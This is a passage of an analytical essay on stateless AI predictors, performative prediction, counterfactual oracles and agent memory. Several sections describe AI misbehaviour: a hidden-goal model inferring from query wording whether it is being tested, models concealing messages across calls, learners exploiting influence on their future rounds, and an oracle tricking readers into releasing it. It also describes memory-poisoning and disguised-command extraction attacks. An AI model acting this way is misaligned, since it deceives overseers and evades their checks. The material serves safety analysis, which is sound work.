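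A Predictor returns only a number, but a scaffold can turn it into an agent by listing 50 possible actions, asking how likely each is to achieve the goal, and taking the one with the highest number. A scaffold can also use the Predictor to generate text. In the 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues point out that you can recover the usual next-token probabilities by asking how likely statements of the form "the text continues with this token" are to be true.

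A scaffold can use the Predictor's probabilities to write text with fewer queries than one might expect. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it can query the probability that the next token is in the first half of the list, choose a half at random according to that probability, and repeat with the chosen half until one token remains. Choosing one token takes 17 queries, so a page of 500 tokens takes 8,500. Limiting the output to a probability slows down a determined user, but doesn't prevent them from building a chatbot or an agent around the Predictor.

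The 2026 paper accepts that the whole system may be agentic even if the Predictor is not. The main defence in both papers is the guardrail. A guardrail that checks each of the 8,500 queries separately would process only questions about single tokens, so it needs a record of earlier queries. The 2025 paper adds that technical measures alone can't prevent misuse, and calls for legislation and international treaties.

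### What a query gives away

Even without a loop, a query can contain a lot of information about a model's situation. Suppose the chemist writes, "Yesterday you gave this compound an 85% chance of dissolving. It didn't, and on Friday we decide whether to keep using you." This query gives the model evidence that it is in use, that someone checks its answers, and that a decision about it is near, although the model stored none of this information itself.

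Most clues to whether a query is a test are less obvious, such as a date long after the training data ends or a file name from a particular laboratory. A hundred tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to about 1,660 bits, and distinguishing a test from real use takes only one. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden agent might use a question's wording to reconstruct the awareness that resets are meant to remove.

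The first safeguard is to ask questions that don't mention the AI. This is easy for a question about solubility but harder for one about something the AI affects, such as how much electricity data centres will use next year. It also doesn't remove indirect clues, such as the date.

Where the AI has to appear, they would add a premise like the one used for self-fulfilling forecasts, for example that someone deletes the answer unread. A correct answer then describes a world where that answer has no effect, so it can't be an attempt to steer anything. They would treat experiment design similarly, placing the AI's own computations outside the imagined world so that its plans don't involve tampering with the data source.

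The stipulation protects when the Predictor answers the question as asked. It is weaker against a network that already has a hidden goal, because the premise is only more text. If every real query includes the same sentence about deletion, the network can use that sentence to recognize real use.

A critic also objected that the answer then describes a world without the AI's influence, which differs from the one where people will use it. The critic added that the AI's electricity, chips and staff would have gone elsewhere in that world. These differences don't affect the solubility of a compound, but they could greatly affect a company's profits or an election.

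### Outputs that come back

Reingestion needs no special software. People paste code from last month's session into a new one, ask an assistant to summarise an email that another assistant wrote, or search a company database full of earlier answers. The person asking may not know that a model wrote the text.

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026), in *Position*, showed that a model can carry information between otherwise independent calls through its own outputs if someone prompts or trains it to. They do not claim that today's models do this unprompted.

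A returning output can matter even when nothing is concealed. If the chemist writes "0.85 on Monday" in a notebook and attaches the notebook to Tuesday's query, Monday's estimate becomes part of Tuesday's evidence, and the Predictor could count its own earlier opinion as independent support. Suppose the odds are even and an independent second opinion in favour would double them, raising the probability from 50% to 67%. If the second opinion is the Predictor's own answer to the same evidence, the probability should stay at 50%. Labelling the source in the query lets the Predictor tell the two cases apart and lets a reviewer see that an old output has returned.

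### Retraining as a form of memory

Logs of old calls can also enter the training data for the next model, which gives a series of stateless versions a memory:

next dataset = old dataset + records made while the old version was in use.

When models are retrained, the dataset acts as state, and each round of training copies some of its information into new weights. A cycle might take months, but every call to the new version can use that information, and resetting the model between calls doesn't remove it. For example, if the dataset includes logs of auditors' questions, the next version could learn what an audit looks like.

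The 2026 paper allows observations made after deployment to be added to the dataset for a later training run. They are added as ordinary records, and the model version whose answers caused the observed effects gets no reward for them.

The format of the records also helps. Bengio and colleagues plan to train the Predictor on data that separates facts from "communication acts", records that a certain source made a certain claim. An old answer would enter the data as a dated record that "the Predictor gave a probability of 0.85 that this compound dissolves", not as the fact that it dissolves.

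This keeps copies of the Predictor's own answer from being counted as independent evidence. Suppose each independent report that the compound will dissolve doubles the odds that it will. Ten such reports multiply the odds by 2¹⁰ = 1,024, but ten web pages that all copied the Predictor's answer should multiply them by 2 at most. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing where the pages got the claim, and people who copy an answer often don't name their source.

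### Predictions that change what they predict

Queries, outputs and retraining can all carry information from one query to the next, but a system trained only to predict might have no incentive to exploit them. That depends partly on what happens when its predictions affect their own accuracy.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that judges a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts of traffic and share prices also change how people drive and trade.

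One of their examples is a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. In a simplified version with illustrative numbers, the coin has a 70% chance of heads if the published forecast for heads is 50%. Each percentage point above 50% in the forecast raises the real chance by 0.2 percentage points.

| Forecast of heads | Real chance of heads | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
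| 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| 83.3% | 76.7% | 0.183 |

The 75% forecast is *performatively stable*, meaning that it is the best forecast for the odds it produces. The 83.3% forecast is *performatively optimal*, meaning that it has the lowest average error once its effect on the odds is included. It overstates the chance of heads by almost seven percentage points, but it scores better because it pushes the coin further towards heads, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

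Suppose a developer starts with the 70% forecast, records how often the coin lands heads, and trains a new model on the results. With enough tosses, the forecasts rise from 70% to 74%, 74.8% and 74.96%, approaching 75%. Each version passes on a fifth of its excess over 50% to the next, like the fading trace in a recurrent network that nobody resets. Retraining fits each new model to what has already happened, so it never leads to 83.3%. A developer would end up there by instead trying many forecasts and keeping the one with the lowest error in use.

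The 2026 paper relies on the difference between those two developers. Both use information about what happened after deployment, but only the second selects a forecast for its effects. The first developer still influences the coin, whose real chance of heads ends up at 75%, but the forecast is honest.

Repeated retraining doesn't always settle on a stable model. For example, if people go to a beach only when the forecast says it will probably be quiet, a forecast of "quiet" brings a crowd. The next model then predicts a crowd, which keeps people away, so each retraining reverses the forecast. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the loss has a suitable shape and the outcomes respond weakly enough to changes in the model. Their framework also assumes that a model's effects don't depend on which models were deployed before it. In reality, the effects of earlier models can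 persist, as when a borrower who defaulted under last year's model has a worse credit record this year.

Comparing forecasts with outcomes would show that the 83.3% forecast is wrong, because the coin lands heads only 76.7% of the time. But such checks can't settle which of several accurate forecasts a system should make. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that a predictor can pass very demanding tests of calibration (agreement between forecasts and frequencies) and still have the largest possible performative error. For example, if an event always happens with the published probability, forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100% are all calibrated, but 50% has the largest squared error. A forecaster rewarded for low error would push the event's probability to 0% or 100%.

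### Incentives that training can hide or reveal

*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) examines when a learning system starts to exploit its influence. One example is a news service that is scored on how well it predicts what users will click. It can raise its score by getting better at predicting or by changing its users so that they are easier to predict. The paper calls an incentive *hidden* if the training method doesn't lead the system to act on it, and *revealed* if it does, given enough capacity and training.

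The simplest test has no input. In each round, the learner guesses two random numbers that both average zero, so guessing 0 for both minimizes the expected squared error in that round. But if the guess for the second number is above 0.5, the first number will be exactly 0 in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always guessing 0 gives an average squared error of 1 + 1 = 2 per round. Guessing 0 for the first number and just over 0.5 for the second in every round reduces the average to about 0 + 1.25 = 1.25 from the second round on.

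Ordinary training passed the test. It adjusts each guess to reduce the error in the current round, and guessing 0.5 increases that error. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs several learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes the training settings. This often led to learners that used the trick, because learners that happened to guess high had lower errors by the end of the interval, and the outer loop copied them.

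The learner in this test consists of two trained numbers. It keeps no record of earlier rounds and receives no information about them, but its guesses can make later rounds easier. If someone froze the two numbers after training, the learner would be a stateless predictor that can still make its own future task easier.

In a simulation of a news service, recommenders trained with the outer loop changed users' interests earlier, faster and more than those trained without it. At the same level of performance, they also caused larger changes in who used the service.

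Krueger and colleagues tested a remedy called context swapping, which moves each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step. If a learner makes the next round easier, another learner gets the benefit. Context swapping worked in the simple tests as long as there were more copies than steps between rounds of selection, but it didn't work well in the simulated news service.

Consequence-invariant training would rule out such an outer loop, since it forbids choosing among saved versions by their effects in use. That rule is easier to enforce inside one company than across an industry. If ten companies release predictors, customers abandon all but the two they find most satisfying, and everyone then copies those two, the market acts as an outer loop that no single developer runs. This loop would be slower and noisier than the one in the experiment, but it could favour the same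 kind of trick.

### Rewarding only the answers nobody reads

One way to remove the incentive is to make sure that an answer can earn a reward only when it has no influence. In the *counterfactual oracle* proposed by Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, a chance event called an erasure occasionally hides the answer from everyone. An automated system then waits for the real outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy. In all other cases, the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down before anyone reads its answer. The reward is

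I × S(F, o),

where I is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise, F is the true value, o is the answer, and S is a score that is highest on average when o is the expected value of F. An answer that would trick its readers into releasing the oracle earns nothing, because whenever there are readers, the reward is already fixed at zero. The best strategy is to give the most accurate answer for a world where nobody reads it.

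An experiment with 26 imaginary companies shows the cost of this. If nobody sees the forecast, the companies make profits of 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people do see it, the profit becomes 70% of that amount plus 60% of the forecast. For a company that would make 6:

| Published forecast | Profit |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 6 | 7.8 |
| 10.5 | 10.5 |

A small neural network trained on the erased cases learned to predict them almost perfectly. It kept making errors in the cases that people saw, where true profits were 30% higher than its forecasts. This quantifies the objection to counterfactual queries, since an answer of 6 is correct for the question the designers asked but wrong for an investor.

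The 10.5 in the last row comes from solving q = 0.7 × 6 + 0.6q. The 2026 paper prefers a forecast of this kind, which is still right after people react to it. As a condition on the deployed answer q, this is

q = Q(y | x, do(deployed answer = q)),

where "do" means that the scaffold sets the answer, so that it affects the future but is not evidence about the past. For the profit there is one such value. For the beach there is none, and the scaffold would release whichever forecast comes closest, probably about 50%. This approach gives the investor a more useful number than the counterfactual oracle does, but it brings back a forecast that moves the market.

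Counterfactual oracles also depend on what people do after an erasure. If the question is whether a medical treatment works, someone has to test the treatment even though nobody saw the answer, or the answer can't be scored. People must also avoid asking a second oracle the same question. If the first oracle predicted that they would, its highest-scoring answer would describe a world where people read the second oracle's answer. The problem is worse with a stateless, deterministic model, because a second copy would return exactly the text that the erasure had hidden.

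The idea doesn't require an AI that maximises rewards. Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, found that a simple sequence predictor can be counterfactual in the same way, which brings it closer to Bengio's Predictor. The Alignment Forum post *Underspecification of oracle AI* argues that counterfactual oracles can be much safer than ordinary ones, but that their safety depends on the exact counterfactual and on how the model represents it internally. It also finds that the counterfactuals people know how to implement are less safe than some they don't know how to implement.

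### Memory without a stake in the future

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that completely breaks Bengio's rule about memory. It works in episodes with a fixed number of steps. At each step, it prints text for a human operator, who types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent learns from everything in every episode so far, but chooses its actions only to maximise the total reward in the current one.

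Suppose one action would earn a reward of 0.9 in the current episode, and another would earn 0.8 but also make the operator more generous in the next 100 episodes. The agent takes the first because it gains nothing from increasing rewards in later episodes. It may remember from earlier episodes how to win the operator over, and it can use that knowledge in the current one.

A short horizon isn't enough, because an agent that could reach the outside world during an episode might persuade someone to interfere with the rewards before the episode ended. Cohen and colleagues therefore put the operator and the computer in a sealed room, and opening the door ends the episode. The operator has already given the last reward before any of the agent's words can affect the outside world. The operator is there to judge tasks that a program couldn't score, and Cohen and colleagues don't count having a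 person there as a safety measure.

The guarantee applies only in the limit, after the agent has learned enough, and it depends on assumptions about how the agent models the world. The algorithm also needs far too much computation to run, because it would have to simulate the entire world under many theories. It is useful here as an example of a system that remembers everything and has no reason to influence its own future.

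Armstrong and O'Rourke impose a similar limit on their second design, an oracle that can choose only from a short list of safe answers. Its reward must depend only on its next answer, or it might give a series of answers that are each harmless but dangerous together. Two oracles could do the same. If messages of up to 5 bits are safe, two oracles could each supply half of a 10-bit answer, but people should score the first half and shut down the first oracle before running the second.

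In the online discussion of the oracle paper, a reader asked whether the proposal assumed that the AI would "play nice". The reply was that designers set the oracle's reward, so they can define it to end with the episode and train the oracle on that reward. That answers the objection for a system that perfectly maximises the stated reward, but Krueger and colleagues' second test suggests that real training does not reliably produce one. Their learner played a game against its own past self, in which cooperating lowered its reward in the current round and raised it in the next. Although training counted only the current round's reward, systems trained with an outer loop, and some trained with a standard method called Q-learning, sometimes learned to cooperate with their future selves.

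Lacking memory and lacking a stake in later calls are therefore different properties, and a system can have either without the other.

| | Training favours effects on later calls | Training favours only the current call or episode |
|---|---|---|
| **Keeps memory** | An agent rewarded for its results over a year | Cohen and colleagues' agent |
| **Keeps no memory** | A frozen copy of Krueger and colleagues' learner that uses the trick | The intended Predictor |

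The system at the bottom left has to rely on queries, outputs that come back to it, and retraining to learn about its progress, unless its situation hardly matters, as in the guessing test. The agent at the top right has all the information it could use for a long plan, but it has nothing to gain from one as long as its training worked and the room stays sealed.

An operator can make almost any finished model stateless by clearing everything it stores between calls. If the model tends to act in ways that improve its results in later calls, clearing storage won't remove that tendency, because it is in the weights. To find out whether a model might have this tendency, an auditor would have to examine how the developer trained it and chose it over other versions, because inspecting the servers won't reveal it.

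## What memory adds and what it puts at risk

Bengio and colleagues argue for stateless systems, but the largest AI companies have spent the past two years adding memory to their products. ChatGPT keeps notes on its users' work and travel plans, and businesses can set up agents that run indefinitely and read their own notes each time they start. In most of these products, the model itself is still stateless and the scaffold stores the memory, so a company can add or remove memory without retraining the model.

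### How assistants and agents remember in late 2026

ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list. According to OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the model added entries only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. Entries went stale because nothing revised them once the events had passed. In April 2025, OpenAI added a background process called *dreaming*, which reviews past chats and writes memories without a user's request.

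A new version of ChatGPT's memory, released in June 2026, updates memories as time passes, so a note that the user is going to Singapore becomes a note that the user went. Users can read and correct a summary of what ChatGPT has stored, and choose which topics ChatGPT should bring up.

Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026) describes a more elaborate, four-layer arrangement for agents. The examples in the last column are invented.

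| Layer | What it holds | What it might hold for the chemist |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The full record of requests, actions and results | The March session in which a compound failed to dissolve |
| Notes | Whatever the agent judged worth keeping | "Warm the ethanol first" |
| Wiki | Linked pages on each topic, drawn from many records | A page on solvents, with links to every test |
| Injected context | A short text that opens every new session | "This user is looking for a cheaper solvent" |

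The agent has to look things up in the first three layers, but it receives the injected context automatically. This context has to stay short because too much of it uses up tokens and makes the model worse at following instructions, according to *Anthropic 揭秘 Claude 智能体记忆架构* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

Anthropic also uses the name "dreaming" for a process that rereads old transcripts, corrects the notes, reorganises the wiki and chooses what to inject. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes a commercial version that runs on a schedule. Developers can let it change the memory automatically or review each change before it takes effect.

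The products furthest from Bengio's rule are "always-on" agents. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026) points out that the name describes only how they seem to the user. Such an agent is asleep most of the time, using no tokens. An event, such as a timer or a message from another program, wakes it. It works through a task, writes what happened to a store and goes back to sleep. Incoming events wait in a durable list, because otherwise a crash could lose one, or two arriving together could start competing runs. The agent can therefore pursue a project for months, although each stretch of work may last only minutes. Everything that connects one stretch to the next is in the store and the list.

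### The price of resending everything

A developer who wants no stored state between calls can still offer long conversations by sending the whole transcript each time. Suppose a conversation has 50 turns, and each adds 1,000 tokens. The first call processes 1,000 tokens, the second 2,000 and the last 50,000. The total is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 1,000 × (50 × 51)/2 = 1,275,000 tokens.

A system that kept its internal state between turns would process each token once, or 50,000 in all. Resending the conversation every turn means processing 25.5 times as many tokens in this example. For n turns the factor is (n + 1)/2, so the waste grows with the conversation. At 100 turns, resending means processing 5,050,000 tokens.

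Prefix caching cuts much of this cost. If a repeated token costs a tenth as much as a new one, the bill for 50 turns of 1,000 new tokens each falls to the equivalent of 172,500 new tokens. Notes can cost even less. If the software retrieves about 750 tokens per turn, as CALMem does, the same 50 turns come to 87,500 tokens, but the model receives only the parts of the conversation that the software selected.

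The Scientist AI would avoid most of this extra processing as long as its questions stand alone. A question about solubility needs a description of the compound, but it doesn't need the previous 49 questions. The more background each question needs, though, the more text a stateless design has to process. If the chemist attaches a 100,000-token lab notebook to each of 50 queries, the system processes 5 million tokens, nearly all of them repeats.

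### Agents with and without their notes

An agent that forgets repeats its mistakes, which is a stronger argument for memory than saving money. Anthropic measured this with the database tasks in the CL-Bench benchmark. An agent answers a series of questions by querying a database and receives the correct solution after each answer. Each question starts a new session, and only the files in a memory folder carry over.

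*에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박, 2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored an average of 0.655 without memory and 0.838 with it, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 went from 0.644 to 0.833. Sonnet, the cheaper model, did much better with memory than Opus did without it.

These gains are large, but the conditions were close to ideal for memory. The benchmark is designed to measure learning from one question to the next, and the agent sees the right answer every time. The agent also has to use those answers well. 杨 reports that the older Sonnet 4.6 wrote down only untested guesses, while Opus 5's notes contained earlier answers, warnings about traps and rules it had checked.

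The InternScience Team's *InternAgent-1.5* (2026) describes a research agent from Shanghai that stores strategies for planning tasks and choosing tools. The team ran the agent with and without this store on GAIA, a set of questions that take several steps and often several tools. Accuracy on the easiest questions was 92.45% either way. On the middle level it rose from 84.88% to 89.53%, but those percentages match 73 and 77 correct answers out of 86, and a difference of four questions could easily be luck. The average number of tool calls fell from 22.69 to 18.52, about 18%, which is probably stronger evidence because it doesn't depend on whether a few answers were right.

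A third experiment nearly found nothing. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about a benchmark called Continual-ARC, describes a stream of small puzzles in which each task disappears for a while, then returns with new input. Each wrong answer or demonstration uses one point from a budget of sixteen, and failing to solve a puzzle uses all sixteen. Memory is useful only if it reduces the number of points used when a task returns.

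Three agent programs ran the stream of tasks with their standard memory features on. The notes they chose to keep contained general advice and saved at most 1.7 points, which is about zero on this scale, even though one agent loaded its notes on practically every return visit. When the researchers told the same agents to store one working program per task, they saved between 17% and 62% of the part of the budget that learning could save.

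On 46 of its 175 return visits, one agent got back notes that named the task. It solved 52% of the puzzles on those visits and 81% on the rest. The agent may have written specific notes mainly about the puzzles it found hardest, so the gap doesn't show that the notes hurt its performance. Memory did change how the agent worked. At the lowest effort setting, it ran code 2.7 times per puzzle with memory on and 15.4 times with memory off.

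Keeping more notes isn't necessarily better. In Anthropic's tests on the video game Pokémon Red, which 杨 also describes, Claude Sonnet 3.7 filled 413 files in 10,000 steps with notes on battles, items and characters, and won one badge. Claude Fable 5 kept nine files of strategies, plans and tested rules, and won four badges. Fable 5 is a far more capable model, so the comparison doesn't show how much its notes contributed to the better result.

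*The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a result in which an agent that only ever added to its memory scored 0.21 after the facts changed, while an agent with no memory scored 0.31. A stateless system has this small advantage by default, because it can't act on an outdated note unless someone puts the note in the query.

### Does general ability need a memory?

Some people who think about advanced AI argue that a system without lasting state can't be fully general, because it lacks a basic human ability and all the others that build on it. This claim is stronger than any benchmark can support. A person who woke up every morning with no memory of the day before could still answer exam questions, but would struggle to learn a trade or notice that the same approach had failed all week. On this view, Bengio's rule limits what a system can do, beyond making it slower or more expensive,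 and competitors will ignore the rule because of that limit.

The usual reply is that the state can be kept outside the model. A scaffold can store the record of a project as plain text and supply it with each query. People can read the record, and a different model can use it to continue the project. Large web services already work this way, with many small stateless programs handling huge amounts of user data stored elsewhere.

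The products of late 2026 mostly support this reply. Demand for assistants that remember was strong, as sceptics of stateless design expected, but companies met it by storing memories in files. Anthropic's study even defines agent memory in a way that excludes changes to the model's weights.

Memory can also be stored inside the model, and the survey by Zhoubian and colleagues lists common problems with this approach. Models that adjust their own weights during use risk drift and instability, and may get better at the wrong objective. Models that compress the past into a recurrent state lose details and confuse items with one another. These errors are also harder to find and correct than a mistake in a text file.

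It is less clear that a record can replace a habit. *ImplicitMemBench* (Qin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply what they have learned without a reminder. Each of its 300 items teaches the model something, presents other material, and then scores the model's first attempt at a situation where the lesson applies. None of the 17 models scored above 66%, well below people. The models did far better at picking up preferences (75.0%) than at learning not to do something (17.6%). The best scores came from DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-32B and GPT-5, which are no longer the strongest models, so the top score may now be higher. Still, an operator who writes "never do this again" in an agent's notes shouldn't assume that the agent will comply.

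A readable record helps only if someone reads it, and few people would check 413 files about a video game. Readable text can also conceal a message, as Salem and colleagues showed with models prompted or trained to do this. The argument that people can check readable memory therefore works best for short records with a named person responsible for them, which is very different from an always-on agent that rewrites its own wiki every night.

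### False memories

Attackers can also target the files that an agent trusts. *Hidden in Memory* studies attacks in which an outside document, web page or code repository causes an assistant to store a made-up fact about its user. The false memory can lie dormant and then influence several later conversations.

The assistants stored the false memory in up to 99.8% of attempts with GPT-5.5 and up to 95% with Kimi-K2.6. Once stored, the memory led to the action the attacker wanted in 60% to 89% of evaluations, depending on the model, which shows that assistants rarely check the contents of their own memory before acting on them. Multiplying the storage rates by these figures would not give the success rate of a whole attack, because the storage rates are best cases for the attacker and the 60% to 89% is a range across models.

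The experiments show that a document's influence can carry over from one conversation to the next in models used by current products. They don't measure how much worse memory makes the problem overall, since a stateless assistant might read the same document repeatedly anyway.

ChatGPT's memory summary and Anthropic's option to review changes both give people a chance to catch a false entry, but the chance may be small. A false memory about a user's preferences looks much like a real one, and a minor entry might not appear in ChatGPT's summary, which OpenAI describes as showing the highlights of what ChatGPT knows.

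Agents also create false memories themselves. In one of the Pokémon runs, Claude wrote down the wrong location for a building. It relied on the note and kept falling into the same trap until dreaming compared the note with the original transcript and corrected it. An operator who deletes raw records to save space or protect privacy loses the means to check notes this way.

### Long runs and long conversations

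Bengio's main worry is about goals, where the evidence is harder to interpret. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) gave agents a goal in their instructions, then put them in situations that pushed them towards a competing one. All the models drifted to some extent. The best, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet with extra scaffolding, kept almost perfectly to its goal for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting. Models tended to drift more as they became more likely to continue patterns in their context.

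Safeguards can weaken in a similar way. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that ChatGPT's safety training can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. In its example, ChatGPT gives a crisis line number when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages it might give an answer that goes against the safeguards.

Microsoft had faced a version of this problem two years earlier and responded by limiting the length of conversations. Within days of the February 2023 launch of a chatbot in its Bing search engine, users were publishing long conversations in which the chatbot insulted them or said it loved them. Microsoft said that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model. On February 17 it limited users to 50 turns a day and five turns per conversation, after which they had to start again with a cleared context.

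Microsoft soon relaxed the forced reset, raising the limit to six turns after four days and to 30 by June. Bing's chatbot later became Copilot, which has kept memories between conversations since 2025. Microsoft was also changing the model and its instructions over the same months, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the limit.

All of these cases can occur without a memory store, because the problem comes from the query growing longer. Resetting the model between calls would have changed nothing for Bing's users. If Microsoft's limit helped, it did so by discarding the transcript.

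Memory could still make drift worse. Suppose an agent rewrites its notes after every run, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of distorting the goal. After 100 runs, the chance that the original goal is intact is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the operator instead stores the goal in a file that the agent can read but not change, rewriting can't distort it. Nobody seems to know the real rate of distortion.

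To find out whether lasting state causes drift, researchers would have to vary it separately from everything that usually comes with it. They could run the same agent with the same tools on short and long tasks, wiping its notes between sessions in half the runs of each length. If the agent abandoned its goal in 8% of long runs with notes, 7% of long runs without notes and 1% of short runs of either kind, task length would be the main cause. If the rate for long runs instead fell from 8% with notes to 1% without them, the notes would be the main cause.

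Most published studies don't isolate the effect of memory. Experiments on drift lengthen the task and the context together, and agents with memory usually also have more tools. Continual-ARC comes closer because it ran the same software with memory on and off, but the agent with memory also ran far less code. CL-Bench makes the cleanest comparison, but it measures only how well the agent does its job, so it would not reveal an agent that used its notes to pursue a different goal.

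### Deleting a memory

Research on agents has focused much more on storing and finding memories than on correcting or removing them, according to a survey of 435 papers that Bronsdon cites. Removal is difficult because the same fact may be in a transcript, a note and a wiki page, and a user who asks the assistant to forget it usually sees only one of them.

In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested this by hiding made-up secret codes in old conversations. They then asked the agent for the codes, either directly, by asking what it remembered about the user, or with a message disguised as a developer's command.

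Storing summaries instead of full conversations made it much harder to extract private codes from the agent's memory. With the small open model Gemma 3 12B and full conversations in memory, the agent answered 57% of questions about the user correctly, but researchers could extract 73% of the codes. With only key facts in memory, it answered 52% correctly and revealed 29% of the codes. Losing five points of accuracy to reduce leakage by 44 points looks worthwhile.

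Summaries made deletion less reliable, though. In a smaller test with 50 cases and two models, the researchers deleted a code from the original conversation but left the summary alone. They could still recover the code about 20% of the time, practically the same rate as before the deletion. In most of the other cases, the summary had never included the code, so deleting the original had done nothing to the copies that existed. When the researchers rewrote the summary, removed it or blacked out the code, they recovered none of the codes.

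A random code is easy to search for. But if the chemist asks an assistant to forget an illness, the summary may contain only a note that the user prefers morning meetings because of hospital visits, and a search for the name of the illness would miss that note. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Dreaming produces this kind of derived text from many conversations at once.

A stateless service has no summaries to clean up, but its operator may still keep logs. If the operator trains the next model on those logs, removing information about one person's illness from the weights is much harder than redacting a line of text.
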